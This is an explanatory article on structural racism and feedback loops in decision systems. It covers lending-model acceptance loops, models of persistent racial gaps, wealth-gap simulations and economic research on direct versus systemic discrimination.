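# Feedback loops in decision systems and structural racism: racial disparities that persist without a discriminatory person or rule

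## What is structural racism, and what is a feedback loop in a decision system?

Structural racism is racial inequality that institutions, norms and past events together create and sustain, whether or not anyone intends it. Sociologists, lawyers and public-health researchers apply the term mostly to the United States. Black people there still own less, die younger and go to prison more often than white people, on average, half a century after Congress outlawed racial discrimination in employment, housing and credit.

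The idea of a feedback loop in a decision system comes from the study of machine learning. Lenders, police forces and hospitals use statistical models to help decide whom to lend to, where to patrol or whom to treat first. Those decisions produce records, which the organisation may use to fit the next version of its model. A mistake about one group can persist through this process for years, even though nobody wants it to and no rule mentions the group.

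Both ideas concern disparities, which here means measured differences between racial groups in a decision or an outcome, whatever their cause.

### Individual, institutional and structural racism

The distinction between individual and institutional racism goes back to *Black Power* (1967), by the civil rights organiser Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton. They describe individual racism as overt acts by particular people that cause death, injury or the destruction of property, and that a television camera can record. They attribute institutional racism to "established and respected forces" and say that the individuals who commit it are hard to identify.

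Their example was Birmingham, Alabama. White terrorists who bomb a Black church and kill children commit individual racism, and most of society deplores it. In the same city, they wrote, five hundred Black babies died each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical facilities, and that was institutional racism. They drew the same contrast in housing. The slumlords, loan sharks and discriminatory estate agents who keep Black families in decaying tenements attract far less condemnation than a mob that stones a Black family out of a white neighbourhood.

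The term "structural racism" came into use later, for something wider than the conduct of any one institution. *Chronic Disparity* (Lawrence and Keleher, 2004), a short paper for a conference on race and public policy, defined it as the normalisation and legitimisation of historical, cultural, institutional and interpersonal dynamics that routinely advantage white people while producing "cumulative and chronic adverse outcomes for people of color". Its signs are inequalities in power, access, opportunity, treatment and the effects of policy. Lawrence and Keleher wrote that it is hard to locate in a particular institution because several institutions and cultural norms, past and present, reinforce one another's effects.

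Grant-Thomas and john a. powell (who writes his name in lower case), two researchers at Ohio State University, probably give the clearest account of how the three levels differ. On the individual level, a person uses discretion to treat someone worse because of race. On the institutional level, the worse treatment comes from the rules and procedures inside one organisation. On the structural level, it comes from the arrangements between organisations and need not be based on race at all. It may be based on income, language or religion, which then interact with race in a regular pattern. They illustrate this with a birdcage, an image borrowed from the philosopher Marilyn Frye. Someone who inspects the cage one bar at a time will not understand why the bird stays inside, because the bars hold it only in combination.

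Writers do not always separate these terms so clearly. Lawrence and Keleher, for example, place institutional racism "within and between institutions", which includes part of what Grant-Thomas and powell reserve for structural racism. *How Structural Racism Works*, an article on racial inequities in health, notes that structural, systemic and institutional racism have no official definition. The definitions agree that racism involves more than private prejudice.

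### One system, many institutions

In *The Race Discrimination System* (2012), the sociologist Barbara Reskin developed the birdcage metaphor into a causal claim. She began by criticizing a common research method. A typical study of the gap between Black and white earnings adjusts for education, then tries to explain only the gap that remains. But education depends partly on where a child grew up and what health care the child had, which also differ by race, so the adjustment hides some of the process that produced the gap.

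Reskin instead treats housing, schooling, work, health, credit and criminal justice as subsystems of one system. They are linked by reciprocal causation, meaning that a disparity in one area contributes to a disparity in another, which then contributes to the first. Residential segregation is a major link. It concentrates Black families in neighbourhoods with weaker schools and poorer health care, and exposes them to exploitative lenders and harsher policing. Weaker schooling lowers earnings, which limits the neighbourhoods a family can afford. A prison record permanently lowers a person's chances of getting a job, credit or housing. Reskin identifies the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal as a forerunner. He concluded in 1944 that the position of Black Americans had no primary cause, because "everything is cause to everything else".

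Reskin says a society has a race discrimination system when it meets three conditions: racial disparities exist in every subsystem, at least some of them result from discrimination, and the disparities in each subsystem are reciprocally linked to those in others. She argues that the United States meets all three. Her article is a review, and she infers the loop as a whole from many studies that mostly looked at one area at a time, a limitation she criticizes. There is a good deal of evidence for the individual links. She also claims that the system as a whole generates a society-wide "über discrimination" that distorts how people perceive race and merit, but this claim is much harder to test.

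### How much intention the structure contains

These authors disagree about intention, and the disagreement is easy to miss because they share so much vocabulary.

Ture and Hamilton define racism as basing decisions and policies on race in order to subordinate a racial group and keep control over it. In their view, institutional racism depends on widespread, active hostility to Black people, so theirs is not a theory of racism without racists. They argue that respectable citizens who would never plant a bomb still support the officials and institutions that keep racist policies going. They did allow that white allies had often furthered white supremacy without realising it or wanting to.

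In *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"*, the economist David McMillon (2024) describes the later range of opinion: Joe Feagin sees a system of intentional exploitation, powell sees institutions whose interactions reinforce racial outcomes intentionally or not, and Reskin sees disparities that spread from sector to sector regardless of intent. Definitions in public health and education tend towards Reskin's view. The review *Racism and mental health and the role of mental health professionals* holds that structural racism does not require the actions or intent of individuals. INEE's *Structural racism*, a glossary entry from a network for education in emergencies, calls it a feature of the systems in which everyone lives rather than something a few people choose to practise. Grant-Thomas and powell go furthest, proposing to define racism by its outcome, racial inequality, and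 to drop intent from the definition. Lawrence and Keleher are harder to place because they count inequalities "whether they are intentional or not" yet describe the whole as a system of white supremacy.

Reskin's own position is a little more demanding than McMillon's summary of it, because her second condition requires discrimination to be at work somewhere. She uses the word broadly, to include automatic bias that people are unaware of and neutral rules that fall harder on one group without good reason, so nobody in her system has to mean harm.

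The statement that a disparity persists "with no one intending it" can mean that people still discriminate, perhaps without realizing it, and that links between institutions spread the effects. It can also mean that the disparity continues even though all discrimination has stopped. Reskin's evidence supports the first claim, but the second is stronger and needs a separate argument.

### Models, training and retraining

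A learned model is a formula whose numbers a computer program sets from past examples, called the training data. For a lender, each example is an old loan, with what the lender knew about the applicant (income, job, earlier debts) and whether the applicant later repaid or defaulted. Training means adjusting the formula's numbers until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The formula then estimates the probability that a new applicant will default.

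The lender uses this number to make decisions by picking a cutoff, lending to applicants below it and refusing the rest. "Decision system" here means the model together with the organisation and the procedure used to act on its outputs. Because borrowers and economic conditions change, the lender will want to retrain the model from time to time, which means fitting it again on newer data. That data may include the results of the system's own earlier decisions.

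A lender finds out about repayment only from the people it approved. Someone it turned away might have repaid every instalment, but its records will never show that. This is called selective observation, which means learning the outcome only for the people or places the system chose.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated the process, which they called an acceptance loop. In each round, the model estimates the probability of default for each applicant in a new simulated batch, and the lender accepts those at or below the cutoff. The simulation reveals only the accepted applicants' outcomes, adds them to the earlier accepted cases and retrains the model on all of them. The researchers ran 500 rounds and drew every batch from the same population, so any distortion had to come from the loop.

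When they tested the resulting model on accepted borrowers, about 1.4 per cent of the loans it ranked safest went bad. On a sample that represented all applicants the figure was about 21 per cent. The model did improve as data accumulated. It nonetheless stayed worse than a comparison model trained on everyone, rejected applicants included, by an average of about six percentage points of bad loans. (No real lender could build the comparison model, since it uses outcomes that a real lender never sees.)

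The same pattern appeared in real loans. Monedo, a company that made small consumer loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have refused. Of the randomly approved loans, 66 per cent went bad, compared with 39 per cent of the 39,579 loans it had accepted in the usual way. The loans accepted in the usual way therefore greatly understated the risk of lending to applicants as a whole.

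Kozodoi and colleagues studied lenders' losses and did not compare racial groups. Their lender was too optimistic, but when this kind of loop harms a group, it is usually because the lender is too pessimistic about that group. A small invented example shows how such pessimism lasts.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10 per cent. Its files hold 1,000 loans to people who had borrowed from a bank before, of whom 80 defaulted, or 8 per cent. They also hold 20 loans to first-time borrowers, of whom 3 defaulted, or 15 per cent. Suppose the true risk is 8 per cent in both groups. Three or more defaults in 20 loans would then happen by chance about one time in five. The lender's model nevertheless puts the risk for first-time borrowers at 15 per cent, so the lender refuses them all. A year later it has another 1,000 records of experienced borrowers but none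 of first-time borrowers. When it retrains the model, the estimate for first-time borrowers still rests on the same 20 loans, so it stays at 15 per cent and the lender refuses them for another year.

If none of the 20 had defaulted, the lender would have kept lending to first-time borrowers, and their repayment records would have raised its estimate towards 8 per cent. Continued lending produces the data that correct an overly optimistic estimate, but under a rule this strict, an overly pessimistic estimate stops the lending that would correct it.

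A second thing happens in the example. The people whom the lender refused still have no bank loan behind them, so next year they apply as first-time borrowers again. The decision has kept out of the files the evidence that might have changed it, and has also left the applicants with the very characteristic that counted against them. A feedback loop, in general, is a process in which a system's outputs change the data or the people it later deals with, and so change its later outputs. (In this case the "change" is to hold still something that would otherwise have moved.)

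### The two loops side by side

The lender's files don't record race, but Reskin notes that American creditors once openly denied credit to Black people. Black applicants may therefore be more likely than white applicants to lack an earlier bank loan. If so, the lender's rule produces a racial disparity in approvals, and retraining preserves it, even though the programmer fitted the formula to accurate records and the loan officer applied the same cutoff to everybody.

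Each of the links Reskin describes can look just as innocent on its own. A school district assigns children by address, an employer asks for qualifications, a bank asks about income, and a seller accepts the buyer who can pay. Each can give a reason unrelated to race. In a segregated city, the four rules together can pass a disadvantage from parents to children.

In practice the smaller loop sits inside the larger one. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* notes that organisations adopt machine learning in societies where discrimination is already tied to racism. In credit markets, for example, discrimination itself contributes to higher rates of default, according to Reskin. A lender's record of who defaulted can therefore be entirely accurate and still include the effects of other lenders' discrimination.

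The resemblance raises two questions. The first is whether anyone can detect such a disparity without following it over time, which some sociologists say is impossible for structural racism. An inspector who read one year of the invented lender's files would find a consistent rule, consistently applied, and it is not obvious what else in those files would reveal the loop. The second is whether the social case and the learned case are the same kind of thing or only similar in structure. Reskin's system spans schools, courts, banks and the housing market, and has a history that includes slavery and legal segregation. The lender's loop needs only a file of old loans and a cutoff, and a model has no institutional history of its own unless the history of the lender and its data counts.

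## Can a racial gap persist after discrimination has stopped?

A racial gap can long outlast the discrimination that caused it. It is harder to say whether the gap must eventually close, because that depends on how strongly disadvantages in different parts of life reinforce one another and whether anything counteracts them.

*The Banality of Racial Inequality* (2015), a book review in the *Yale Law Journal*, contains a thought experiment in which everyone in the United States takes a pill that makes them and their descendants unable to perceive race. They also forget everyone's past race, including their own, and the government erases race from every record. After that, nobody can discriminate by race. Nobody can measure a racial gap either, but one can still exist. Would the people once seen as Black, and their children, remain poorer?

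### How a gap fades, and what can stop it

McMillon built a mathematical model of what would have to happen for the answer to be yes. It begins with an injustice that happens once and then stops. The injustice leaves a gap, which he measures in standard deviations, so that someone with a wealth gap of 2 stands two standard deviations below the white average. If nothing keeps the gap going, it shrinks by the same proportion in every period:

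x(t) = d · x(t−1)

Here x(t) is the average gap in period t, and d, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that gap that remains in the next period.

McMillon assumes that gaps fade when left alone, and defends this by counting anything that would stop the fading, such as compound interest on inherited wealth, as amplification. Amplification means that an initial disparity grows, or fades more slowly, because parts of a system act on one another. This is a reasonable way to set up the problem, but the model can only show what would keep a gap open, not whether any actual gap is closing.

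The simplest kind of amplification is a spillover in one direction. Suppose that past injustice has left Black Americans with more criminal records, and that employers avoid applicants with records. The gap in criminal records then adds to the gap in employment, even if employers treat Black and white applicants with the same record alike. In each period, the employment gap equals a share d of its previous size plus b times the gap in records. McMillon proves that the employment gap is temporarily larger than it would otherwise be but still goes to zero. Nothing replenishes the gap in records, so it shrinks as before and eventually adds almost nothing to the employment gap.

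The outcome can change when the second gap feeds back into the first, which McMillon calls reinforcement. His example is wealth and neighbourhoods, which Reskin also links in a circle through schools and earnings. Each gap now keeps the share d of itself and gains something from the other. The wealth gap gains b times the neighbourhood gap, and the neighbourhood gap gains c times the wealth gap. McMillon shows that both still fade if

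d + √(bc) < 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which both gaps eventually grow or shrink each period. If it is exactly 1, the gaps last for ever, and if it is above 1, they grow.

In an invented example, two gaps both start at 1, and each would shrink to 0.8 of its size every period if left alone. If each gap also adds b times its own size to the other, the two stay equal, and both are multiplied by 0.8 + b every period.

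| Link between the two gaps | Left after 10 periods | Left after 30 periods |
|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| One way only: the first adds 0.2 of its size to the second | 0.38 (second gap) | 0.01 (second gap) |
| Both ways, b = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Both ways, b = 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

After ten periods, slightly more of the second gap remains with the one-way spillover than with the weaker two-way link, but after thirty periods, much less does.

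McMillon's condition depends on the product of b and c, so a strong link in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, but if either is zero, both gaps fade. Closing one gap accomplishes less than cutting a link. Suppose a programme eliminates the first gap in the bottom row of the table and leaves the second at 1. One period later, the first has grown back to 0.2 and the second has fallen to 0.8. Both then approach 0.5 and stay there. McMillon suggests that the effect of a modest health-education programme might fade in a similar way, because an unchanged wealth gap still limits what people can afford to eat.

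The bottom row requires two numbers to add up to exactly 1. With b = 0.25, both gaps would pass 1.6 after ten periods and keep growing without limit, which is no more believable. McMillon concedes this but argues that in more realistic, nonlinear models, strong reinforcement brings a gap to some stable level instead. The range just below the threshold may matter more in practice. With b = 0.19, about 90 per cent of each gap would remain after ten periods, or roughly 250 years if a period is a generation.

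### Inheritances, school taxes and job referrals

McMillon's b and c are letters, and someone has to say what they stand for. The legal scholar Daria Roithmayr (2008), in *Them That Has, Gets*, offers several candidates. (The thought experiment about the pill comes from a review of her later book.)

Roithmayr uses the term "lock-in" for an advantage that renews itself after the conduct that created it has stopped. She takes the idea from antitrust law. Some commentators argue that Microsoft kept its hold on the market for operating systems even after it stopped its illegal conduct, because programmers wrote software for the most popular system and customers bought the system with the most software. In Roithmayr's account, white homeowners' associations, unions and estate agents' boards behaved like cartels under slavery and segregation, and shut Black and Latino people out of good houses,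 jobs and schools. She argues that the advantage they gained now renews itself through ordinary practices that don't refer to race.

She names Gunnar Myrdal, who used the phrase "circular and cumulative causation", as one of her forerunners. According to CORE Econ's teaching text *Persistent racial inequality in the United States*, Myrdal concluded in 1944 that dealing with one cause of racial inequality and leaving the others would make no lasting difference. The invented programme above fails for much the same reason. In CORE Econ's account, however, discrimination is itself one of the causes in Myrdal's loop, so he anticipated the loop but not necessarily the claim that it can run without discrimination.

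In Roithmayr's account, racial gaps persist most directly through families. In 1999 the typical white family had a net worth of $81,000 and the typical Black family $8,000. She cites the economists Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst, who found that 27 per cent of white people and 7 per cent of Black people got help from their parents with the down payment on a house. This difference explained about a quarter of the racial gap in home ownership. Home owners can later borrow against the house to send their own children to college, so families can pass on the advantage without anyone considering race.

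American school districts raise much of their money from local property taxes, and Roithmayr uses a model by the economist Roland Bénabou to show how this can separate rich families from poor ones. Two neighbourhoods start with the same mix of rich and poor families. One begins to spend slightly more on its schools, so its houses become more expensive, and some of the richer families in the other neighbourhood move in. The neighbourhood they leave is now poorer and spends less on schools, which gives the next richest families a reason to go. This continues until nobody left behind can afford to move. Real American neighbourhoods did not start out mixed. Segregation had kept Black families from bidding on houses, so white families bought them at lower prices, and Black families who arrived later paid the full price.

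Hiring through personal contacts can also sustain a racial gap in jobs. In a study of professional, technical and managerial workers, the sociologist Mark Granovetter found that 56 per cent had got their job through a personal contact. People's contacts tend to be of their own race, so a firm with a white workforce that hires through its employees will mostly hear about white candidates. Roithmayr also relies on Deirdre Royster's research on Black and white men who had attended the same high school. White shop teachers there were much more likely to put white pupils than Black pupils in touch with someone who could get them hired. But this is awkward evidence for a loop without discrimination, since those teachers treated pupils differently by race.

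The evidence on family wealth is mixed too. *The Banality of Racial Inequality* reports that the sociologist Dalton Conley accounted for the entire average wealth gap by including parents' wealth along with other characteristics. The economists Joseph Altonji and Ulrich Doraszelski compared siblings and rejected the idea that parents' wealth explains why white people accumulate wealth faster, though parents' wealth might still give them a head start.

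Roithmayr and Derek Robinson tested the neighbourhood loop in a computer simulation. Black families make up a fifth of the households on a grid and start with 60 per cent less wealth than white families, on average. For the first 20 rounds, Black families may not move next to white families; then the rule ends. No family cares about the race of its neighbours. A family moves if it can find neighbours at least 15 per cent richer than its current ones and is at least as wealthy as the new neighbours are on average. In 24 of 25 runs, the households stayed largely segregated by both race and wealth.

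This outcome depends a good deal on how Roithmayr and Robinson set up the simulation. Families gain wealth only from their own existing wealth and that of their neighbours. They earn no wages, so a poor family in a poor neighbourhood has hardly any way to catch up.

Institutions can also keep an old system because replacing it is expensive. In *Locked in Inequality* (2003), Roithmayr argued that this had happened with public school fees in South Africa, where the cost of changing to an inclusive system could stop even officials fully committed to ending racial disparities.

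### The wealth gap under equal conditions

*Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the ratio of white to Black wealth per person in the United States since 1860. The ratio fell from nearly 60 to 1 on the eve of the Civil War to 23 to 1 in 1870, 10 to 1 in 1920 and 7 to 1 by the 1950s. Seventy years later it was still 6 to 1. The paper then presents a simulation in which income helps poor families catch up.

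They then asked what would have happened if, from 1870 on, both groups had saved the same share of their income and their wealth had risen in value at the same rate. For each group the simulation uses the equation

W(t+1) = (1 + q) · [W(t) + s · Y(t)]

where W is wealth per person, Y is income per person, s is the share of income saved and q is the yearly rise in the value of what people own. Derenoncourt and colleagues set s at 5 per cent and q at 1 per cent for everyone. They started from the estimated gaps of 1870, which were 23 to 1 in wealth and 3.6 to 1 in income, and let incomes grow at their historical average rates, 2.3 per cent a year for Black Americans and 2 per cent for white Americans.

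In 1870 Black Americans had wealth equal to about one year's income, and white Americans had wealth equal to 6.6 years' income. Saving 5 per cent of income added about 5 per cent to Black wealth in a year but less than 1 per cent to white wealth, so the simulated ratio of white to Black wealth falls quickly at first. As Black wealth grows relative to income, the same saving rate adds a smaller percentage to it, and the ratio falls more slowly. The simulated ratio is 3 to 1 in 2020 and still 1.4 to 1 in 2200, with full convergence more than 200 years away.

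The "equal conditions" here exclude income. The researchers used historical incomes, which contain the effects of job discrimination and inferior schooling after 1870. In another version, they set the income gap to its 2020 level from 1870 onward, and the wealth ratio in 2020 came out at 1.8 to 1. Black Americans still have only about half the income of white Americans in that version. The researchers add that wealth would have taken more than 150 years to even out even if incomes had become equal right after Emancipation.

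This is very slow fading rather than lock-in, but the gap's recent history looks more like a loop. The white-to-Black wealth ratio has been rising again since the 1980s, which Derenoncourt and colleagues attribute largely to differences in what Black and white households own. Between 1983 and 2019, Black households held 9 per cent of their assets in shares and white households 18 per cent, while Black households held much more of their wealth in housing. Share prices have risen five times as much as house prices since 1950, so the gap can widen even if everyone earns the same return on the same share.

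Outside the wealthiest tenth of Americans, who are nearly all white, Black and white Americans had almost the same holdings of shares. This suggests that having little wealth leads to lower returns, which leave people with less wealth. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Black Americans also face a higher risk of unemployment, which makes shares a worse investment for them, and some may distrust financial institutions because of past losses.

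Two historical cases can be compared with the simulations. Emancipation destroyed the slave wealth of the richest slaveholding families in the South, but they regained their position within a generation, partly through marriage and social connections. This fits McMillon's point that a closed gap may reopen if other advantages remain. In the Cherokee Nation, an 1866 treaty gave formerly enslaved people the right to claim land, and the racial wealth gap there fell relative to the rest of the South. This suggests that the starting position matters too, though the new landowners also seem to have felt more secure in their property than Black farmers elsewhere.

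### If discrimination has not stopped

Discrimination in the United States has not ended, so a country with equal conditions is hypothetical. Derenoncourt and colleagues acknowledge that equal conditions are unrealistic. Their simulation fits the actual history best if Black Americans saved 1.3 percentage points less of their income than white Americans and their wealth gained value 0.2 points more slowly. They list exclusion from banks, obstacles to buying land, and the violent destruction or seizure of property among the likely reasons. Roithmayr also holds that intentional discrimination remains a significant cause of racial disparities. She argues only that structural inequality would persist if such discrimination vanished tomorrow. *The Banality of Racial Inequality* similarly describes past racism as "no longer required, even if it is still present".

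The objection is right that a persistent gap does not prove there is a loop. If the invented example has no links between the two gaps, and fresh discrimination adds 0.05 to each in every period, each gap settles at 0.25, where the fading in each period exactly offsets the new harm. That gap will look as permanent as one that a loop sustains without new discrimination. Linking the gaps with b = 0.1 doubles both to 0.5 under the same amount of discrimination, and they would take longer to fade if the discrimination stopped.

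A more serious difficulty is that the links in a loop can themselves consist of discrimination. McMillon excludes only permanent injustices that come from outside the system. He allows for discrimination that existing gaps or beliefs produce, and gives an example from the economist Glenn Loury. A taxi driver believes that Black passengers tend to rob drivers, so she generally refuses to pick them up. Honest Black passengers give up on taxis while robbers keep trying, so the few Black passengers she does pick up confirm her belief. Like the lender who never sees refused applicants repay, she doesn't see the evidence against her belief. This loop could continue forever, but she would be discriminating the whole time. Showing that a gap persists without discrimination therefore requires knowing what people do when one gap adds to the other, as well as showing that b and c are large. Down payments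 and property taxes are better examples of such a gap than the shop teachers.

### No discriminator now, and no discriminator ever

Nearly all the models above start from a past injustice. That starting point suits the claim that a racial gap can persist after discrimination has stopped, but it leaves open whether a gap could arise if there had never been any discrimination.

Some economists think a racial gap could outlast discrimination. In *Group Inequality*, Bowles, Loury and Sethi (2014) identify conditions under which inequality persists between groups that have equal ability, can borrow equally well and face no discrimination in the labour market. The main conditions are segregated social networks and peer effects, which make acquiring skills more worthwhile for people whose peers have them. Even a negligible initial difference may then grow. In an earlier working paper by Bowles and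 colleagues, inequality emerges even when the groups start out equal. In a related model, Bowles and Sethi find a threshold level of integration above which group inequality cannot last.

These results depend on segregation, which the models take as given. People might keep to their own group out of habit or affection, as Roithmayr thinks they often do, in which case no one needs to discriminate. But in the United States, laws and covenants caused much of the segregation. McMillon reserves the word "inequity" for racial inequality that stems from an injustice, so his definitions would also exclude a gap that arose without one.

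Chance would also have to determine which group falls behind. Roithmayr illustrates this with the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportions soon settle, but at a different level each time. *The Banality of Racial Inequality* reports five simulated runs, of which two ended with less than 20 per cent red balls and two with more than 80 per cent. When the reviewer changed the rule after the first hundred draws, so that each new ball had a random colour, the proportions drifted back towards equality. The effect of early luck therefore lasted only while the rule favoured the leading colour.

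The reviewer objects that the early draws from the urn are random, whereas cartels rigged early competition in American history. Roithmayr partly anticipates this objection, writing that slavery and segregation were more like a fire or flood than a small random event. Chance might explain why one of two equal groups fell behind, but it poorly explains why Black Americans fell behind in city after city.

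## Can structural racism be detected only by following outcomes over time?

Researchers can sometimes detect structural racism without following outcomes over time if they know which other decisions to examine. According to a popular account, structural racism is harder to detect than other kinds because researchers have to examine data over time. The account cites a conference paper by Lawrence and Keleher, but they wrote only that structural racism is hard to locate in a particular institution.

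That difficulty is about where to look, not how long to look. Grant-Thomas and powell compare structural racism to a birdcage, and an inspector could examine every bar of the cage in one afternoon. Lawrence and Keleher count past institutions among the causes, but their charts compare rates of home ownership and credit refusal among white, Black and Hispanic people with the same incomes, without following anyone over time. *Structural Racism and Health Inequities*, a review of ways to think about structural racism in health research, concentrates on segregation, immigration policy and effects across generations. Effects across generations take a long record to study, but one census is enough to measure segregation.

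The popular account could mean that data over time help to detect structural racism, which hardly anyone would dispute. It could also make the stronger claim that structural racism can be detected only with such data, so that every test of a single moment must miss it.

### What an ordinary test of discrimination leaves out

The best argument for the strong claim starts from how economists usually test for discrimination. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers invented job applications that are alike except for a name that suggests the applicant's race, and count the replies. Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 such applications to 108 of the largest American employers for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

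Studies of this kind measure direct discrimination, which means different treatment because of group membership, with everything else the decision-maker sees held equal. (The title uses "systemic" in another sense. In an earlier version, Kline and his co-authors applied the word to illegal discrimination concentrated in certain large companies.)

Reskin's objection to studies that adjust for education applies here too. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives the example of police discrimination that leaves Black people with more criminal records than white people who would do a job equally well. An employer then applies the same rule about records to everybody. A researcher who sends this employer pairs of applications with matching records will find no discrimination, because the employer treats matching records alike. But Black applicants still get fewer jobs than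 equally able white applicants, and the study misses this because matching the records removes the effect of the police discrimination.

In *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, the sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager (2020) urge economists to study institutional discrimination, which can work through organisations or the law and carries past discrimination into the present. They write that whether anyone now decides to discriminate "can be immaterial". If they are right, a researcher seems to need to trace the whole sequence of events, from the police stop to the rejected application.

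The argument shows that a snapshot fails to detect structural racism when it compares applicants who are alike in too many respects, but not that it would also fail if the applicants were alike in fewer respects.

### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

The economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas have worked out what the other kind of snapshot would look like. The experiments in their article changed over several versions before it appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Bohren, Hull and Imas 2025). The results given below for the journal version's two field experiments come from the October 2024 manuscript, and three other experiments come from the December 2023 version.

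They treat society as a network of decisions. A teacher grades a pupil, a police officer stops a driver, a manager reads an application. Each decision can change what later decision-makers see in a person's file, or what the person is able to do. The researcher picks one decision to study, and also picks a reference qualification, the measure by which two people count as equally qualified. Three definitions follow:

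- Direct discrimination occurs when the decision-maker treats a white person and a Black person with the same file differently.
- Total discrimination is the whole difference in average treatment between white and Black people with the same reference qualification.
- Systemic discrimination is the part of that difference that would remain if the decision-maker applied a single rule to both groups. It enters through other characteristics, such as a criminal record, that decisions made elsewhere or earlier have shaped.

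For people with any given qualification,

total discrimination = average direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

In a hypothetical example of this calculation, an employer calls back 30 per cent of white applicants with work experience and 20 per cent of those without it. For Black applicants, the rates are 25 and 10 per cent. The reference qualification is schooling, and among people with the same schooling, 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants have experience. Overall, the employer calls back 26 per cent of white applicants and 16 per cent of Black applicants, so total discrimination is 10 percentage points.

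The direct part is the average amount white applicants gain from being white, given their mix of experience. The 60 per cent with experience gain 5 points and the rest gain 10, for an average of 7 points. The systemic part is the gap that would remain if the employer applied its rule for Black applicants to everyone. Under that rule, the white mix of experience yields 19 per cent and the Black mix yields 16 per cent, a gap of 3 points.

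Starting from the Black applicants' mix instead would give 8 points of direct and 2 points of systemic discrimination. Bohren and colleagues accept either order, or the average of the two, so the exact share of a gap that counts as systemic always depends on which method the researcher chooses. The total is 10 points in any order, but it changes with the reference qualification. If the researcher had required equal experience as well as equal schooling, the systemic part would have disappeared.

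### Who counts as equally qualified

Bohren and colleagues illustrate the choice with three imaginary economists who study the same clinic. A nurse records each patient's medical history, and a physician reads the notes and decides whether to recommend bowel cancer screening.

One economist gives a physician identical notes for white and Black patients and finds that the physician recommends screening slightly less often for the white patients. A second economist has white and Black patients tell a nurse identical histories. White patients now get the recommendation slightly more often, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language. A third economist screens a random sample of patients afterwards and compares white and Black patients with the same cancer status. The white patients were much more likely to have gotten the recommendation, because Black patients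 less often know whether a parent or grandparent had cancer, since their families have had less contact with doctors.

All three economists have measured something real. The physician partly corrects for the language in the nurses' notes, which looks like discrimination against white patients to anyone who starts from those notes. None of the economists followed a patient for years, yet the last comparison detected a disadvantage that goes back to the patients' grandparents. This is a problem for the strong claim that structural racism can be detected only by following outcomes over time. But the comparison required a fact that the clinic's files did not contain. To get it, the economist had to screen people at random, including some whom the physician would have sent home, just as a lender would have to make some loans it would normally refuse.

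An experiment in the December 2023 version shows that the reference qualification can even reverse the finding. Bohren and colleagues had 100 workers count zeros in tables and randomly assigned each one to group a or group b. Another 300 people, called recommenders, guessed each worker's output from a noisy score. The researchers had shifted the scores up by one point on average for group a and down by one point for group b. Some recommenders knew each worker's group, and all knew how the scores worked.

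On a scale from 1 to 7, recommenders who did not know the workers' groups rated group b workers 0.85 points below equally productive group a workers. Among recommenders who knew the groups, the gap was 0.46 points, so they corrected for about half of the disadvantage. These recommenders rated group b workers 0.66 points above group a workers with the same score, and a researcher who compared only people with equal scores would therefore report discrimination against group a. Other participants saw only ratings by recommenders who had not known the groups. Telling these participants the workers' groups did not reduce the gap.

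At one extreme, a researcher can treat everybody as equally qualified and count the entire racial gap as total discrimination. Bohren and colleagues think most sociological work on systemic discrimination in effect does this. At the other extreme, the researcher can use the file itself as the reference qualification and count only direct discrimination. Statistical analysis cannot determine which reference qualification is correct, because the choice depends on which earlier decisions the researcher wants to hold the system responsible for.

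Earlier decisions may make a person's file misleading, as when police record one group more often for the same conduct, or uninformative, as when a bank's past refusals leave a good borrower without a credit history. Bohren and colleagues call both informational systemic discrimination. A judge who knows about biased policing can discount the records, but discounting doesn't help a lender who has no credit history to look at. Earlier decisions may also change what people can do, for example by denying them training. Bohren and colleagues call this technological systemic discrimination, and it is the hardest kind to distinguish from a difference that discrimination did not cause.

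### The iterated audit

To measure systemic discrimination in hiring, a researcher needs to know how much employers discriminate at each stage and how the result of one stage affects the next. Bohren and colleagues use the term "iterated audit" for a study that measures both.

In the first field experiment described in the October 2024 manuscript, researchers sent invented job applications to car-industry firms. Some applicants had no work experience, and others had held one earlier job in the same sector and area.

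| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callbacks, no experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| Callbacks, one earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

An ordinary correspondence study gives its applicants some experience, so it would find only the results in the bottom row. But the callbacks beginners get, shown in the top row, affect who gains experience. Experience raised callback rates by 9.5 percentage points on average, and white beginners were nearly twice as likely as Black beginners to get a callback that could lead to that experience.

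To estimate how many beginners would gain experience, Bohren and colleagues surveyed 107 hiring managers, who said that 55 per cent of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer, with little difference by race. The share who gain experience also depends on the number of vacancies. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each application succeeds or fails independently. With one vacancy, about 14 per cent of white beginners and 7 per cent of Black beginners would find work. With eight, the median in the places studied, the figures would be 70 and 45 per cent. With fifty, nearly everyone in both groups would have a job. Early discrimination therefore creates the largest difference in experience where jobs are neither very scarce nor plentiful.

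At the median number of vacancies, total discrimination in the second round was nearly twice direct discrimination, so an ordinary audit of experienced applicants would have missed almost half of the total. The exact proportion deserves some caution. The researchers chose the car industry because earlier work had found the largest racial gap there, and they relied on managers' own estimates of how often callbacks become offers. The difference between the two gaps in the table is also only marginally significant.

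Bohren and colleagues studied a process that unfolds over time without following applicants through it. The applicants were fictitious, and the researchers measured each link in the process separately, then combined the measurements by calculation.

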